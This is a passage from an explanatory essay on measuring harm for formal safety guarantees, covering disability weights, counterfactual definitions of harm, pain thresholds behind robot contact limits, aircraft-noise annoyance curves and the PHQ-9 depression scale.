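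The weights are sensitive to wording. In the 2010 surveys, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. The researchers then rewrote the description to mention difficulty in communicating and relating to other people, and the weight rose to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. Both new values lie far outside the old uncertainty intervals. For deafness, the rewording alone would have changed a verified limit on a system's expected health burden more than sixfold.

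The probit model also assumes that people disagree only because two conditions are close in severity. If they disagree about depression because they imagine it differently, the model will treat that disagreement as evidence that the conditions are close in severity. The same person's answers can also vary. Of 7,810 respondents who saw the same pair twice in one session, 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

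Salomon and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in how they fixed the 0 and the 1 on the scale. In the European surveys, many people seemed to have answered the questions about health programmes at random, so they used a small number of answers from the earlier web survey instead. Respondents to that survey had chosen to take part, and 93% of them had higher education. The 2021 edition of the study still relies on the same surveys and the same type of question, as *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes.

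It's also unclear how far one set of weights fits everybody. In the 2012 study, each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues took this as strong evidence against the idea that such judgments vary widely between cultures. However, each survey contributed to the pool, and two sets of weights can correlate highly even when one is consistently larger. For *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016) put similar questions to households in a poor part of Cape Town. Their weights differed significantly from the global ones, according to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*.

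The weights can still help governments compare the burdens of many diseases, which is their purpose. With them, researchers have put fractures and depression on a common scale, but the values on that scale depend on choices that a proof would have to take as given.

### Thresholds, averages and trade-offs

Many specifications can do without such a scale. The statement "the probability of an injury of AIS 3 or higher is at most 1%" makes sense on an ordinal scale, because renumbering the grades in any way that keeps their order changes the threshold's name but not which injuries meet it. The car-safety curves for AIS 3+ avoid the trouble with the ISS for the same reason. Michell's objection doesn't apply either, because the statement doesn't assume that severity comes in amounts.

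A limit on average harm depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. Suppose that every accident with robot A causes a grade 3 injury, while accidents with robot B cause grade 1 and grade 4 injuries equally often. The average is 3 for robot A and 2.5 for robot B, so B looks safer. If we renumber grade 4 as 8, B's average rises to 4.5 and A looks safer.

A designer can avoid averages by setting a separate limit for each grade, for example a risk of at most 1% for grade 3 or higher and at most 0.01% for grade 4 or higher. With enough such limits, the designer can express a fairly detailed attitude to risk on an ordinal scale. But some robots will do better on one limit and worse on another, and the order of the grades doesn't determine which robot is preferable. For a specification to let a system trade ten small harms against one large harm, or an injury against an episode of depression,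 somebody has to supply weights, because they can't be derived from the order of the harms.

A threshold requires people to tell reliably which cases lie above it, and this is hard when the harm is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system harms 1 user in 1,000, and that a questionnaire detects 80% of the harmed users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 80 of the 100 who were harmed and 999 who were not, so only about 7% of the flagged users were harmed. Researchers can still calculate the true rate of harm if they know the false alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, the questionnaire would flag another 100 people, as many as the system harmed.

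### Construct validity and measurement invariance

A harm scale also needs *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after, because a scale can classify cases reliably and still measure something else. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for attributes, such as anxiety, that no single observation defines. Researchers support a claim of validity by showing that the score behaves as theory predicts. For example, a valid score for distress should rise after a bereavement, fall with effective treatment, and agree more closely with other measures of distress than with measures of how readily people complain.

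Disability weights show how easily a change of wording can change what is measured. Salomon and colleagues set out to measure loss of health, which they distinguished from loss of welfare, which is broader and depends on a person's society and circumstances. How much deafness isolates someone arguably depends on those circumstances, so the new wording for hearing loss may have brought in some of the welfare loss the study meant to exclude. But the old wording left out much of what makes deafness a burden. Better data could not decide between the two wordings, because they describe different things.

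*Measurement invariance* is the property that a score means the same across groups and times. In symbols, if X is the score and θ the true level of the attribute, then

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

which means that people with the same true level have the same chance of each score whatever group they belong to. If two groups are equally distressed but one is less willing to admit it, a single cut-off will miss more harm in the reticent group. A proof that uses the cut-off will then guarantee less protection to that group while appearing to treat both alike.

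Physical scales can fail this test as well. Among Baker and colleagues' patients with an ISS between 10 and 19, those aged 70 or over died at more than eight times the rate of those under 50. The same score therefore indicates a different threat to life at different ages, though it may still indicate the same amount of tissue damage, which older people are less able to survive. Doctors can adjust for age because they can count deaths in each age group. Distress has no such independent count, so it is much harder to tell whether two groups differ in what they feel or in how they answer.

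### Missed harm

The errors described so far all affect a guarantee in the same way. Let S be the event that a run of the system violates the specification, and H the event that harm occurs. Every harmful run either violates the specification or complies with it, so

P(H) = P(H and S) + P(H and not S) ≤ P(S) + P(H and not S)

The certificate bounds only the first term on the right, P(S), and not the second, which is the probability of missed harm. Suppose a verifier proves that the system violates its specification in at most 1 of 10,000 runs, and that harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs that comply. The bound on total harm is then 0.0001 + 0.001, or about 11 in 10,000, of which missed harm contributes 10. If the developers improve the certificate a hundredfold, to one violation in a million runs, the total falls only to about 10 in 10,000.

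One of the two ways to control the second term is to use a conservative specification, which counts every harmful run as a violation and so makes the term zero. For example, a robot that never comes within reach of anyone can't crush a person's hand, but it also can't hand anyone a cup. For psychological harm, the equivalent might be a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything personal. It would also turn away people it could have helped, and a refusal might itself distress some of them.

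The other way is a dose-response relation. With a rising risk curve r and an exposure limit d*, the bound becomes

P(H) ≤ P(d > d*) + r(d*)

The verifier bounds the first term and the curve bounds the second, as the Head Injury Criterion curve does for car crashes. An engineer can also write the curve into the world model so that the proof formally covers both terms, but the result is only as reliable as the curve. Having such a curve is the practical advantage of bodily injury over harms without one, though the advantage shrinks where the curve predicts poorly, as with concussion.

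Without a curve or a conservative specification, developers have to estimate missed harm by watching what happens when the system complies. If no harm appears in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. To show that missed harm is below 1 in 10,000, and so no larger than the certified term in the example, they would need about 30,000 compliant runs without harm. Someone would have to follow up the people affected by each run for as long as the harm might take to appear, using a measure that would detect it.

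## Defining harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened

Developers who follow up a chatbot's users can learn how many became depressed or lost money, but not how many would have done so anyway. Several researchers therefore define harm as a difference between what happened and what would have happened if the system had acted otherwise. This definition doesn't require a physical dose, so it covers a broken rib and a bad investment in the same way, provided somebody can say how well off the person is in each outcome.

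### The counterfactual comparative account

The most widely discussed definition of this type is the *counterfactual comparative account*. An action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They compare the action with a default action, which whoever applies the formula has to choose. It might be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. If an agent takes action a in context x and outcome y follows, the harm is

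h(a, x, y) = sum over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action, and y* is an outcome that might have followed from it. P is the probability of that outcome, given everything that actually happened. U is the person's utility, a number that measures how well off she is. The last factor is the utility she lost compared with y*, or zero if y* would have been no better for her. Averaging h over the possible outcomes of a gives the expected harm, which an agent can calculate before acting.

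The probabilities come from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and background factors, such as a patient's genes. To find out what would have happened, a researcher infers the background factors from what did happen, changes the action and solves the equations again.

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients recover, but doctors prefer treatment 1. In the causal model, half of all patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2, and these traits are independent. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills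 the allergic patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Benefit is calculated the same way, by counting the patients who would have done worse without treatment. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and treatment 2 saves 40%. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both, which is also the rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility, so an agent that only maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. They propose that agents instead maximise U − λh, where h is harm and λ is the agent's *harm aversion*. With any λ above zero, the agent prefers treatment 1.

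The researchers applied this to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a dose-response model fitted to randomised trials. The dose that reduces symptoms most on average is 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below 19.3 mg can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%. Harm here means that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have without the drug. Side effects do not count, because the researchers set utility equal to the reduction in symptoms.

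A specification based only on outcomes cannot reliably express the doctors' preference. Richens and colleagues prove that for any objective that scores only the action, context and outcome, there is some change in the environment after which maximising it leads to needless harm, meaning that another action would have had at least as high an expected utility and less expected harm. The theorem depends on their definition of harm and on some mild conditions. In one example, an AI assistant manages an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, and if it is risk-averse enough it cancels the investment, because it treats losses from the market like losses it caused. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade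 if λ is above about 12 and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

### What a trial cannot show

If researchers compared each treatment with no treatment in a large randomised trial, they would find both times that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients recover. These results are consistent with any harm rate between 0% and 20%, since the patients who die after treatment might all have died without it or might all have recovered. A larger trial would not narrow the range, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The difference between harm rates of 0% and 10% comes entirely from the causal model, which includes the facts that treatment 1 never makes anyone worse and that allergy is independent of robustness.

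This is less serious for a guarantee than it sounds, because a verifier can use the upper limit of 20%. Richens and colleagues also describe how to calculate upper bounds when the causal model is unknown. But the bound would be the same for both treatments, so the guarantee would not distinguish between them, as the definition was meant to do.

Some statisticians do not think the distinction should affect treatment. According to *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating a patient whenever treatment raises the average recovery rate, while Mueller and Pearl would also consider how many patients the treatment harms and how many it benefits, and give harm more weight.

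### Preemption and failure to benefit

The philosopher Ben Bradley has proposed abandoning the concept of harm and replacing it with better-behaved notions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote his verdict that the comparative account faces apparently fatal counterexamples, that no rival account has won acceptance, and that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble". He considered two problems especially serious.

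One problem for the comparative account is *preemption*, in which a second cause would have produced the same result. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. The other problem is distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him.

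Beckers and colleagues try to solve both problems with a new definition. To an ordinary causal model they add an outcome variable O, a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a *default utility* d. An action x that leads to outcome o harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- H2: there is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

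"Caused" has a technical meaning here, taken from Halpern's earlier work. When we test what would have happened under x′, we may hold other variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default utility is that of being alive.

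The default utility resolves the golf club case. Robin has no reason to expect the clubs, so d is his utility without them. H1 therefore fails, and Batman has not harmed him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, d would be higher and the same act would count as harm. Beckers and colleagues similarly count not tipping a waiter as harm in the United States, but not in European countries where waiters don't expect a tip.

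Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by other means. They treat not giving the clubs as the default action, unless Robin has already paid for them. In cases of preemption, they calculate harm only along selected causal paths. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they ignore the effect of Alice's robbery on what Eve does, and find that Alice harmed Bob.

Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths gives the modeller extra freedom to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier dead. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The soldier dies either way, but if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him. By H1 and H2, the officer therefore harmed him.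 Holding facts fixed gives a sensible answer for Batman but a strange one for the soldier, so someone still has to judge whether the model fits the case.

Bradley is right that no single comparison matches every intuition about harm, and both teams in effect concede this by making the default an input. But his conclusion would change little about a safety guarantee. A designer could follow his advice, stop using the word "harm" and limit "loss of utility compared with a stated default" instead. The proof would be the same, and the designer would still have to defend the default to the people the system affects.

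### How much harm

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues turn their yes-or-no definition into an amount. If x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and the harm of x is the largest such value over all alternatives. A person's loss therefore never counts from a starting point higher than the default.

For the two treatments, this gives different figures from those of Richens and colleagues. If the default is being cured, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Of the 20% who die after treatment 1, four in five (16% of all patients) would have survived with treatment 2, so choosing treatment 1 caused their deaths. Treatment 2 directly kills 20%, and all of them count as harmed, including those whom the disease would have killed.

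Beckers and colleagues think "no treatment" is a bad default, because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. Dalrymple's example of a specification, which puts a limit on injuries to people who would have been unharmed if the AI controller had done nothing, has the same feature. It gives the system a safe fallback, but it also allows the system to do nothing about injuries it could have prevented. The objection is weaker against an agent that maximises U − λh, because recovery raises U. Such an agent would choose no treatment over treatment 2 only if 0.8 − 0.1λ were below 0.5, which requires a λ above 3. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, as in a drug trial, and that the right baseline for a doctor who neglects a duty to give treatment 1 is treatment 1.

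### A chatbot's advice about savings

None of this depends on the harm being bodily. Suppose, with all figures invented, that a user asks a chatbot what to do with her savings of £20,000. The chatbot recommends a speculative fund, she puts all the money into it, and a year later she has £14,000. To apply the formula of Richens and colleagues, let the default action be that the chatbot declines to recommend anything. Let her utility be the number of pounds she has after a year, leaving aside how well money represents well-being. The causal model must then supply the probabilities of what she would have done without a recommendation:

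| Without a recommendation, she would have | Probability | Savings after a year | Loss due to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept her money in a savings account | 0.6 | £20,000 | £6,000 |
| bought the same fund on a friend's tip | 0.3 | £14,000 | £0 |
| bought something riskier | 0.1 | £8,000 | £0 |

The harm is 0.6 × £6,000 = £3,600. In the last row the advice saved her £6,000, but the formula counts this as a benefit and does not subtract it from the harm.

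A guardrail would have to calculate the expected harm before she receives the advice. Suppose the fund had a 30% chance of falling to £14,000 and a 70% chance of rising to £23,000, and that the probabilities in the table are the same in both cases. If the fund rises, none of her alternatives would have left her with more, so the advice does no harm. The expected harm is therefore 0.3 × £3,600 = £1,080. The expected benefit, calculated the same way, is £2,490. An agent that maximises her expected savings would give the advice, but one with a harm aversion above about 1.3 would withhold it.

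Each input can change the answer considerably. If the default is a recommendation to use a savings account, and she would have followed it, the harm of the £6,000 loss rises from £3,600 to £6,000. If the friend's tip had a probability of 0.6 and the savings account only 0.3, the harm would fall from £3,600 to £1,800. Another user might lose the same amount but have £200,000 more in the bank. The harm to this second user is the same as to the first if utility is measured in pounds, but about a thirteenth as large if utility is the logarithm of total savings.

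The definition in *Quantifying Harm* gives a harm of £6,000 if the default utility is £20,000, even if the user would have bought the fund on a friend's tip. This is because the chatbot could have recommended a savings account instead, and we assume she would have followed that advice. The chatbot could also have named a share that tripled in value, and without the cap at d, its failure to do so would count as a harm of £46,000.

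The probabilities in the table are the hardest part to obtain. A developer could withhold recommendations from a random group of users and see what they do with their money. This would give the average behaviour of all users, but the formula is about those who followed the advice and lost money. People who readily take a tip from a chatbot may also readily take one from a friend, in which case the average would overstate the harm.

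### What the definitions take as given

All these definitions are exact in form but take the measurement of well-being as given. Beckers and colleagues assume that the modeller already has a utility function and a default, and add that anyone who claims that harm occurred must justify both. Richens and colleagues leave the same choices to the practitioner. Neither definition specifies how much utility a user loses by becoming anxious, or whether a month of anxiety is worse than losing £500. Disability weights could supply some of the utilities, but they are sensitive to wording, so the result would be too.

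The seriousness of the objection depends on what the specification limits. The formulas in Richens and colleagues' work and in *Quantifying Harm* both subtract one utility from another, so they need an interval scale, and few psychological measures qualify as one. Conditions H1 and H2 only compare utilities. They require a ranking of outcomes and a decision about where the default falls in it, so an ordinal scale is enough, as it is for a limit on AIS 3+ injuries. A guarantee based on H1 and H2 would still need a ranking that people accept and a causal model that predicts the outcomes.

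Adding up the harms of different people also requires assuming that one unit of harm means the same for everyone. Beckers and colleagues also want to penalise policies that concentrate harm on an identifiable group, which requires listing the groups in advance and setting the size of the penalty. They consider weighting probabilities too, because people often treat a very small risk as no risk. In their example, a manufacturer can halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash by making driverless cars travel at 80% of the speed limit. Most buyers would rather go faster, and a weighting that rounds the risk down to zero would also favour the higher speed. Such a weighting may describe buyers accurately, but a safety specification that used it would ignore rare disasters, which guarantees are often meant to prevent.

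People can disagree even about which actions were available. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car hits a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, is slightly hurt. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the manufacturer can say that the car prevented it. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. The two sides are using models that include different actions. The definition makes this difference explicit but does not determine which model is right.

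Like these causal definitions, the head-injury curve does not define a serious injury, but takes that definition from the Abbreviated Injury Scale. This division of work is reasonable, and the causal definitions do part of it well because they separate the losses a system causes from those that would have happened anyway. A scale and a curve for anxiety or lost savings would fit into these definitions, but somebody still has to produce them.

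### Harm as a yes-or-no event

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* treats harm as a yes-or-no event H and is explicitly neutral between the two teams' definitions. Its bound works with either definition, or with none. The paper assumes that someone has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and leaves for future work where data about H would come from and how to translate ordinary language into a random variable.

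The paper also proves a tighter version of the bound described earlier. This version ranks the candidate theories of the world by their weight after the evidence and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability predicted by any of the remaining theories.

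Relying on the most pessimistic theory can make the guardrail too strict, as the researchers found in a simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions, and harm was defined exactly, as a reward above a set threshold. With α close to zero, many theories remained and the guardrail rejected almost every action, while with α close to one, it rejected few actions and harm was frequent. For psychological harm, theories could also differ about what counts as harm, and observations might never rule out the strictest of them. The paper lists as unsolved the related problem that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

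A further difficulty is that the system observes only records of harm. Suppose that H = 1 means that harm happened in one theory, and that someone recorded harm in another. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so evidence cannot favour either. If the records become inaccurate, the evidence favours the second theory, because it still predicts them correctly. If a developer relied on complaints to record distress, for example, the resulting bound would apply to the probability of a complaint rather than of distress.

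## Pain and annoyance as responses to physical exposures

Safety engineers already use people's reports of pain to set limits. The contact limits for robots that work beside people come partly from experiments in which volunteers pressed a button when pressure began to hurt. Pain is a feeling, but instruments can measure the force that causes it, so a psychological harm can have a physical dose. Annoyance at aircraft noise also has a physical dose, although estimates of how much annoyance a given level of noise causes have changed a great deal in forty years.

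### Pain limits for robots

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, which limits how hard a robot that shares a workspace with people may press on or strike 29 regions of the body. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, give two reasons why the limits are based on pain instead of injury. First, nobody had accurate data on where mild injury begins, and collecting it would have meant injuring people. Second, pain begins at lower pressures than injury, so a robot that causes no pain should cause no injury.

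The University of Mainz supplied the pain data, with funding from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers, at 29 points on the body. A machine pressed a square plunger, 14 millimetres across with rounded edges, against the skin. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second until the volunteer pressed a button. *Pressure pain thresholds*, by Geissler, Letzel and colleagues, reports that the researchers measured each point three times, in random order and never twice in a row.

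DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines the threshold as the point where a rising sense of pressure first becomes pain. It calls this a mental variable, perceived and evaluated in the brain, which differs between people and in the same person at different times. At the chewing muscle the median threshold was 15 newtons, and the middle 80% of volunteers ranged from 9 to 26. At the pad of the index finger the median was 58 newtons, with a range of 35 to 102. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds.

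These thresholds give a dose-response relation directly, because the risk of pain at a given pressure is the share of people whose threshold lies at or below it. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on 90 Korean men at 15 points and published enough detail to read off the curve. For the forehead, where they had usable data from 87 men, it runs as follows:

| Pressure on the forehead (N/cm²) | Share of men who had reported pain |
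|---|---|
| 58.9 | 5% |
| 72.5 | 25% |
| 93.9 | 50% |
| 123.8 | 75% |
| 167.3 | 95% |

An engineer who wants at most a 5% risk of pain can set the limit d* at 58.9 N/cm², using the same method as for the skull-fracture curve. ISO/TS 15066, however, sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the recorded thresholds, where three quarters of the volunteers had already reported pain. Such a limit makes sense if the harm to avoid is injury and pain serves as an early warning, but if the harm predicate were "the worker feels pain", it would permit pressures that harm most workers.

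The evidence that pain comes before injury is good but indirect, because every test stopped at the volunteer's own pain threshold. In Mainz, 16 of 12,047 measurements left a small bruise, all from the second round of testing onwards. In Korea, a dermatologist examined photographs taken after each of 4,050 tests and found mostly dents and reddening, which usually faded within hours. A limit at the 75th percentile would allow a pressure of 124 N/cm² on a man who feels pain at 60, and these experiments did not test whether that would injure him.

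Even a physical dose can be measured in more than one way, such as by total force or by local pressure. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of these safety limits, describes the usual conversion from a pressure limit to a force limit, F = A·p, where A is the area of contact. This assumes that the pressure is even, but Geissler and colleagues used a pressure-sensitive film and found sharp peaks, especially over bone. At the finger pad, the median peak pressure at the onset of pain was 185 N/cm². Multiplying that by the plunger's area of 1.96 cm² gives 363 newtons, about six times the force at which half the volunteers had reported pain. ISO/TS 15066 guards against this error by limiting both the total force and the highest local pressure.

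### Pain in the 2025 standard

The main international standard for installing industrial robots now includes these limits. The foreword to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, lists the content of ISO/TS 15066 among the material it incorporates. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the old and new editions, reports that the method of limiting power and force is now a formal requirement, but the table of pain thresholds is in an "informative" annex, so it is guidance and not binding. The thresholds may also change, because work on a new ISO document about biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

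The standard applies to workplaces where the public has no access and the operators are working adults. That restriction fits the data, since DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily transfer to sick people. Using the same limits for a household robot would require new evidence for children and frail adults.

Pain does not fully meet the condition that independent observers agree on whether harm occurred, because only one person can feel it. Researchers instead check whether that person gives the same answer when tested again. Park and colleagues found good repeatability at 13 of their 15 points. This shows that people apply their own standard consistently, though two people may still press the button at different intensities of feeling. Metalworkers' higher thresholds could reflect tougher hands or a different idea of what counts as pain, which is again the problem of measurement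 invariance.

The two laboratories' results also differ somewhat. At the index finger pad, the 90th percentile threshold was 341 N/cm² in Mainz and 236 in Korea. The Korean volunteers were all men, and they were told to stop at 4 or 5 on a pain scale from 0 to 10, described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. Both differences should have raised their thresholds. The gap may come from the pressure sensors or from differences between the people tested. A designer who doesn't know which can use the lower set of limits, but the robot will then have to move more slowly.

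For working adults and a slow squeeze, then, a feeling can have a dose-response relation that engineers are able to use.

### How many people aircraft noise annoys

In 1978 the American acoustician Theodore Schultz published *Synthesis of Social Surveys on Noise Annoyance*, which combined surveys of people living near airports, roads and railways. He converted their noise measurements to the *day-night average sound level*, or DNL, which averages sound energy over 24 hours after adding 10 decibels to noise at night. Because the surveys used different questions, he also had to judge which answers counted as "highly annoyed". Eleven of the surveys agreed closely, and he proposed their average as a single curve relating DNL to the percentage of people highly annoyed by any kind of transport noise.

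A US federal committee refitted the curve in 1992. With L as the DNL in decibels, its version is

P(highly annoyed) = 1 / (1 + exp(11.13 − 0.141·L))

At 65 decibels this gives 12.3%.

Later research fitted a separate curve to each source of noise. Henk Miedema and Catharina Oudshoorn's *Annoyance from Transportation Noise* (2001) found that aircraft annoyed more people than road traffic at the same level, and road traffic more than trains. At 65 decibels, the curves give about 26% of people highly annoyed by aircraft, 16% by road traffic and 9% by trains. The World Health Organization's *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018) relied on a newer review with a steeper curve for aircraft. The WHO treated 10% of people being highly annoyed as the benchmark for harm and recommended keeping aircraft noise below 45 decibels, where the newer curve gives 9.4%.

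The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then published its own survey, the *Neighborhood Environmental Survey*, in January 2021. The agency chose 20 airports to represent 95 busy ones and mailed questionnaires to 40,000 households over a year from October 2015. The questionnaire asked how much each of 13 things, including litter, crime and aircraft noise, had bothered, disturbed or annoyed people at home. Recipients could not tell that the survey was about airports. The researchers matched the 10,328 replies to noise levels they modelled from flight records.

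Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA releases long awaited study on noise annoyance* (2021), a law firm's summary, gives the results as ranges, which appear beside the older curves here:

| Curve | Noise | Highly annoyed at 60 dB | Highly annoyed at 65 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schultz, 1978 | All transport | 8% | 15% |
| US revision, 1992 | All transport | 6.5% | 12.3% |
| Miedema and Oudshoorn, 2001 | Aircraft | 17% | 26% |
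| WHO, 2018 | Aircraft | 36% | 46% |
| FAA, 2021 | Aircraft | 43.8–53.7% | 60.1–70.9% |

The two European curves use a measure that also adds 5 decibels to evening noise levels, but the effect of this is small compared with the differences in the table.

Residents at 65 decibels were as annoyed as the 1992 curve had predicted for noise 17 to 20 decibels louder, since the curve reaches 60.1% at 82 decibels and 70.9% at 85. The figures for 60 decibels give the same shift. DNL averages sound energy, so a rise of that size corresponds to 50 to 100 times as many identical flights.

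### Why the curves differ

Aircraft noise annoys more people than the old curve predicted, and the FAA says the possible reasons still need to be explored. In a follow-up telephone survey of about 2,000 people, most of those likely to be annoyed said aircraft had startled, frightened or woken them at home. These experiences help explain the annoyance, but not why it is more common than predicted.

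Part of the gap existed from the start, because Schultz pooled aircraft with sources that seem quieter. The acoustician Karl Kryter objected to this pooling in 1982. But Miedema and Oudshoorn's aircraft curve gives only 26% at 65 decibels, so pooling cannot explain a figure above 60%.

The definition of "highly annoyed" also changed. Schultz counted roughly the top 28% of each answer scale, and Miedema and Oudshoorn used the same cut-off. FAA slides show that the agency counted the top two of five answers, which is 40% of the scale. A lower cut-off will count more people as highly annoyed. Miedema and Oudshoorn published a second curve with an even lower cut-off, the midpoint of the scale, and it gives about 48% for aircraft at 65 decibels. The cut-off could therefore account for much of the difference between the FAA's result and their first curve, though apparently not all of it.

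Annoyed people may also have been more likely to reply, and only about a quarter of households replied. If nobody who ignored the questionnaire was highly annoyed, and the response rate was the same at every noise level, then 16 to 18% of all households at 65 decibels would have been highly annoyed. That is still above the 12.3% of the old curve but below the European figures. This extreme case is implausible, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the people who didn't answer.

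People's reactions may also have changed. Sabine Janssen and colleagues tested this in *Trends in Aircraft Noise Annoyance* (2011), using data from 34 airports, and found that annoyance at a given noise level had risen over the years. Of the differences in method they examined, only the type of answer scale could statistically account for the trend, and other findings led them to reject it as a satisfactory explanation. They found no sign that people had become more sensitive to noise in general.

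Other researchers doubt the recent curves. Truls Gjestland argued in 2018 that the WHO's curve was based on an unrepresentative selection of surveys, and Rainer Guski and colleagues, who had made the selection, defended it in a published reply. People near airports that are expanding or changing their flight paths tend to report more annoyance at the same noise level, so the mix of airports in a review can move the curve even if nobody's reactions have changed.

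Some politicians blame the noise measure, DNL. In *Letter to Steve Dickson, Administrator for the Federal Aviation Administration*, Norton wrote on behalf of the congressional Quiet Skies Caucus that the survey shows the agency's method is deeply flawed. DNL does treat a few loud flights and many quieter ones as equal if their total energy is the same, and residents may not. But a higher annoyance curve doesn't by itself show that DNL is the wrong measure of exposure, because annoyance still rose with DNL in the new data. Critics would need to show that another measure predicts annoyance better.

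### What a noise limit can guarantee

The level of noise is a poor predictor of how any one person will react. In *Community Response to Noise* (1988), R. F. S. Job reviewed earlier surveys and found that exposure typically explained less than 20% of the variation between individuals, while attitudes to the source of the noise and personal sensitivity explained more. This makes it hard to promise a particular resident that they won't be annoyed. It is less of a problem for a limit on the share of residents who are highly annoyed, because individual differences largely average out over a large population, provided that the mix of attitudes and sensitivities stays the same.

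Drift in the curve is harder to deal with. Suppose a verifier had proved in 2015 that an aircraft routing system would keep every home at or below 65 decibels, and the system's developers had used the 1992 curve to promise that at most 12.3% of residents would be highly annoyed. The proof about decibels would have been correct, but by the FAA's count, about two thirds of the people living at the limit would have been highly annoyed. No one could have detected this from the noise measurements.

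Preventing this would have required a safety margin of 17 to 20 decibels, which no airport near a city could easily meet. The alternative is to give the curve an expiry date and repeat the survey before it passes. The Schultz curve was last thoroughly reviewed in 1992, more than two decades before the new questionnaires went out, yet the agency still calls it the accepted standard on its survey page, last updated in August 2023. Decibels provided a stable measure of exposure, but the annoyance people reported depended on how they felt about aircraft and how researchers asked them, and both can change while the noise stays the same.

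## Psychological harm from experiences

Instruments can measure the force of a painful squeeze or the level of aircraft noise, but not the dose of an assault, a neglected childhood or a month of conversations with a chatbot. Researchers have still looked for dose-response relations in such experiences, usually by counting the experiences and grading their psychological effects with questionnaires or interviews. They have made more progress in grading the effects than in counting the experiences.

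### Grading depression and post-traumatic stress

The nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) is widely used to assess depression. Each item names a symptom of major depression, such as low mood or poor sleep, and people rate how often it has bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27. Its developers, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, set mild depression to start at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20 in *The PHQ-9* (2001). They chose these numbers partly because clinicians would find them easy to remember, and partly because other boundaries worked about as well.

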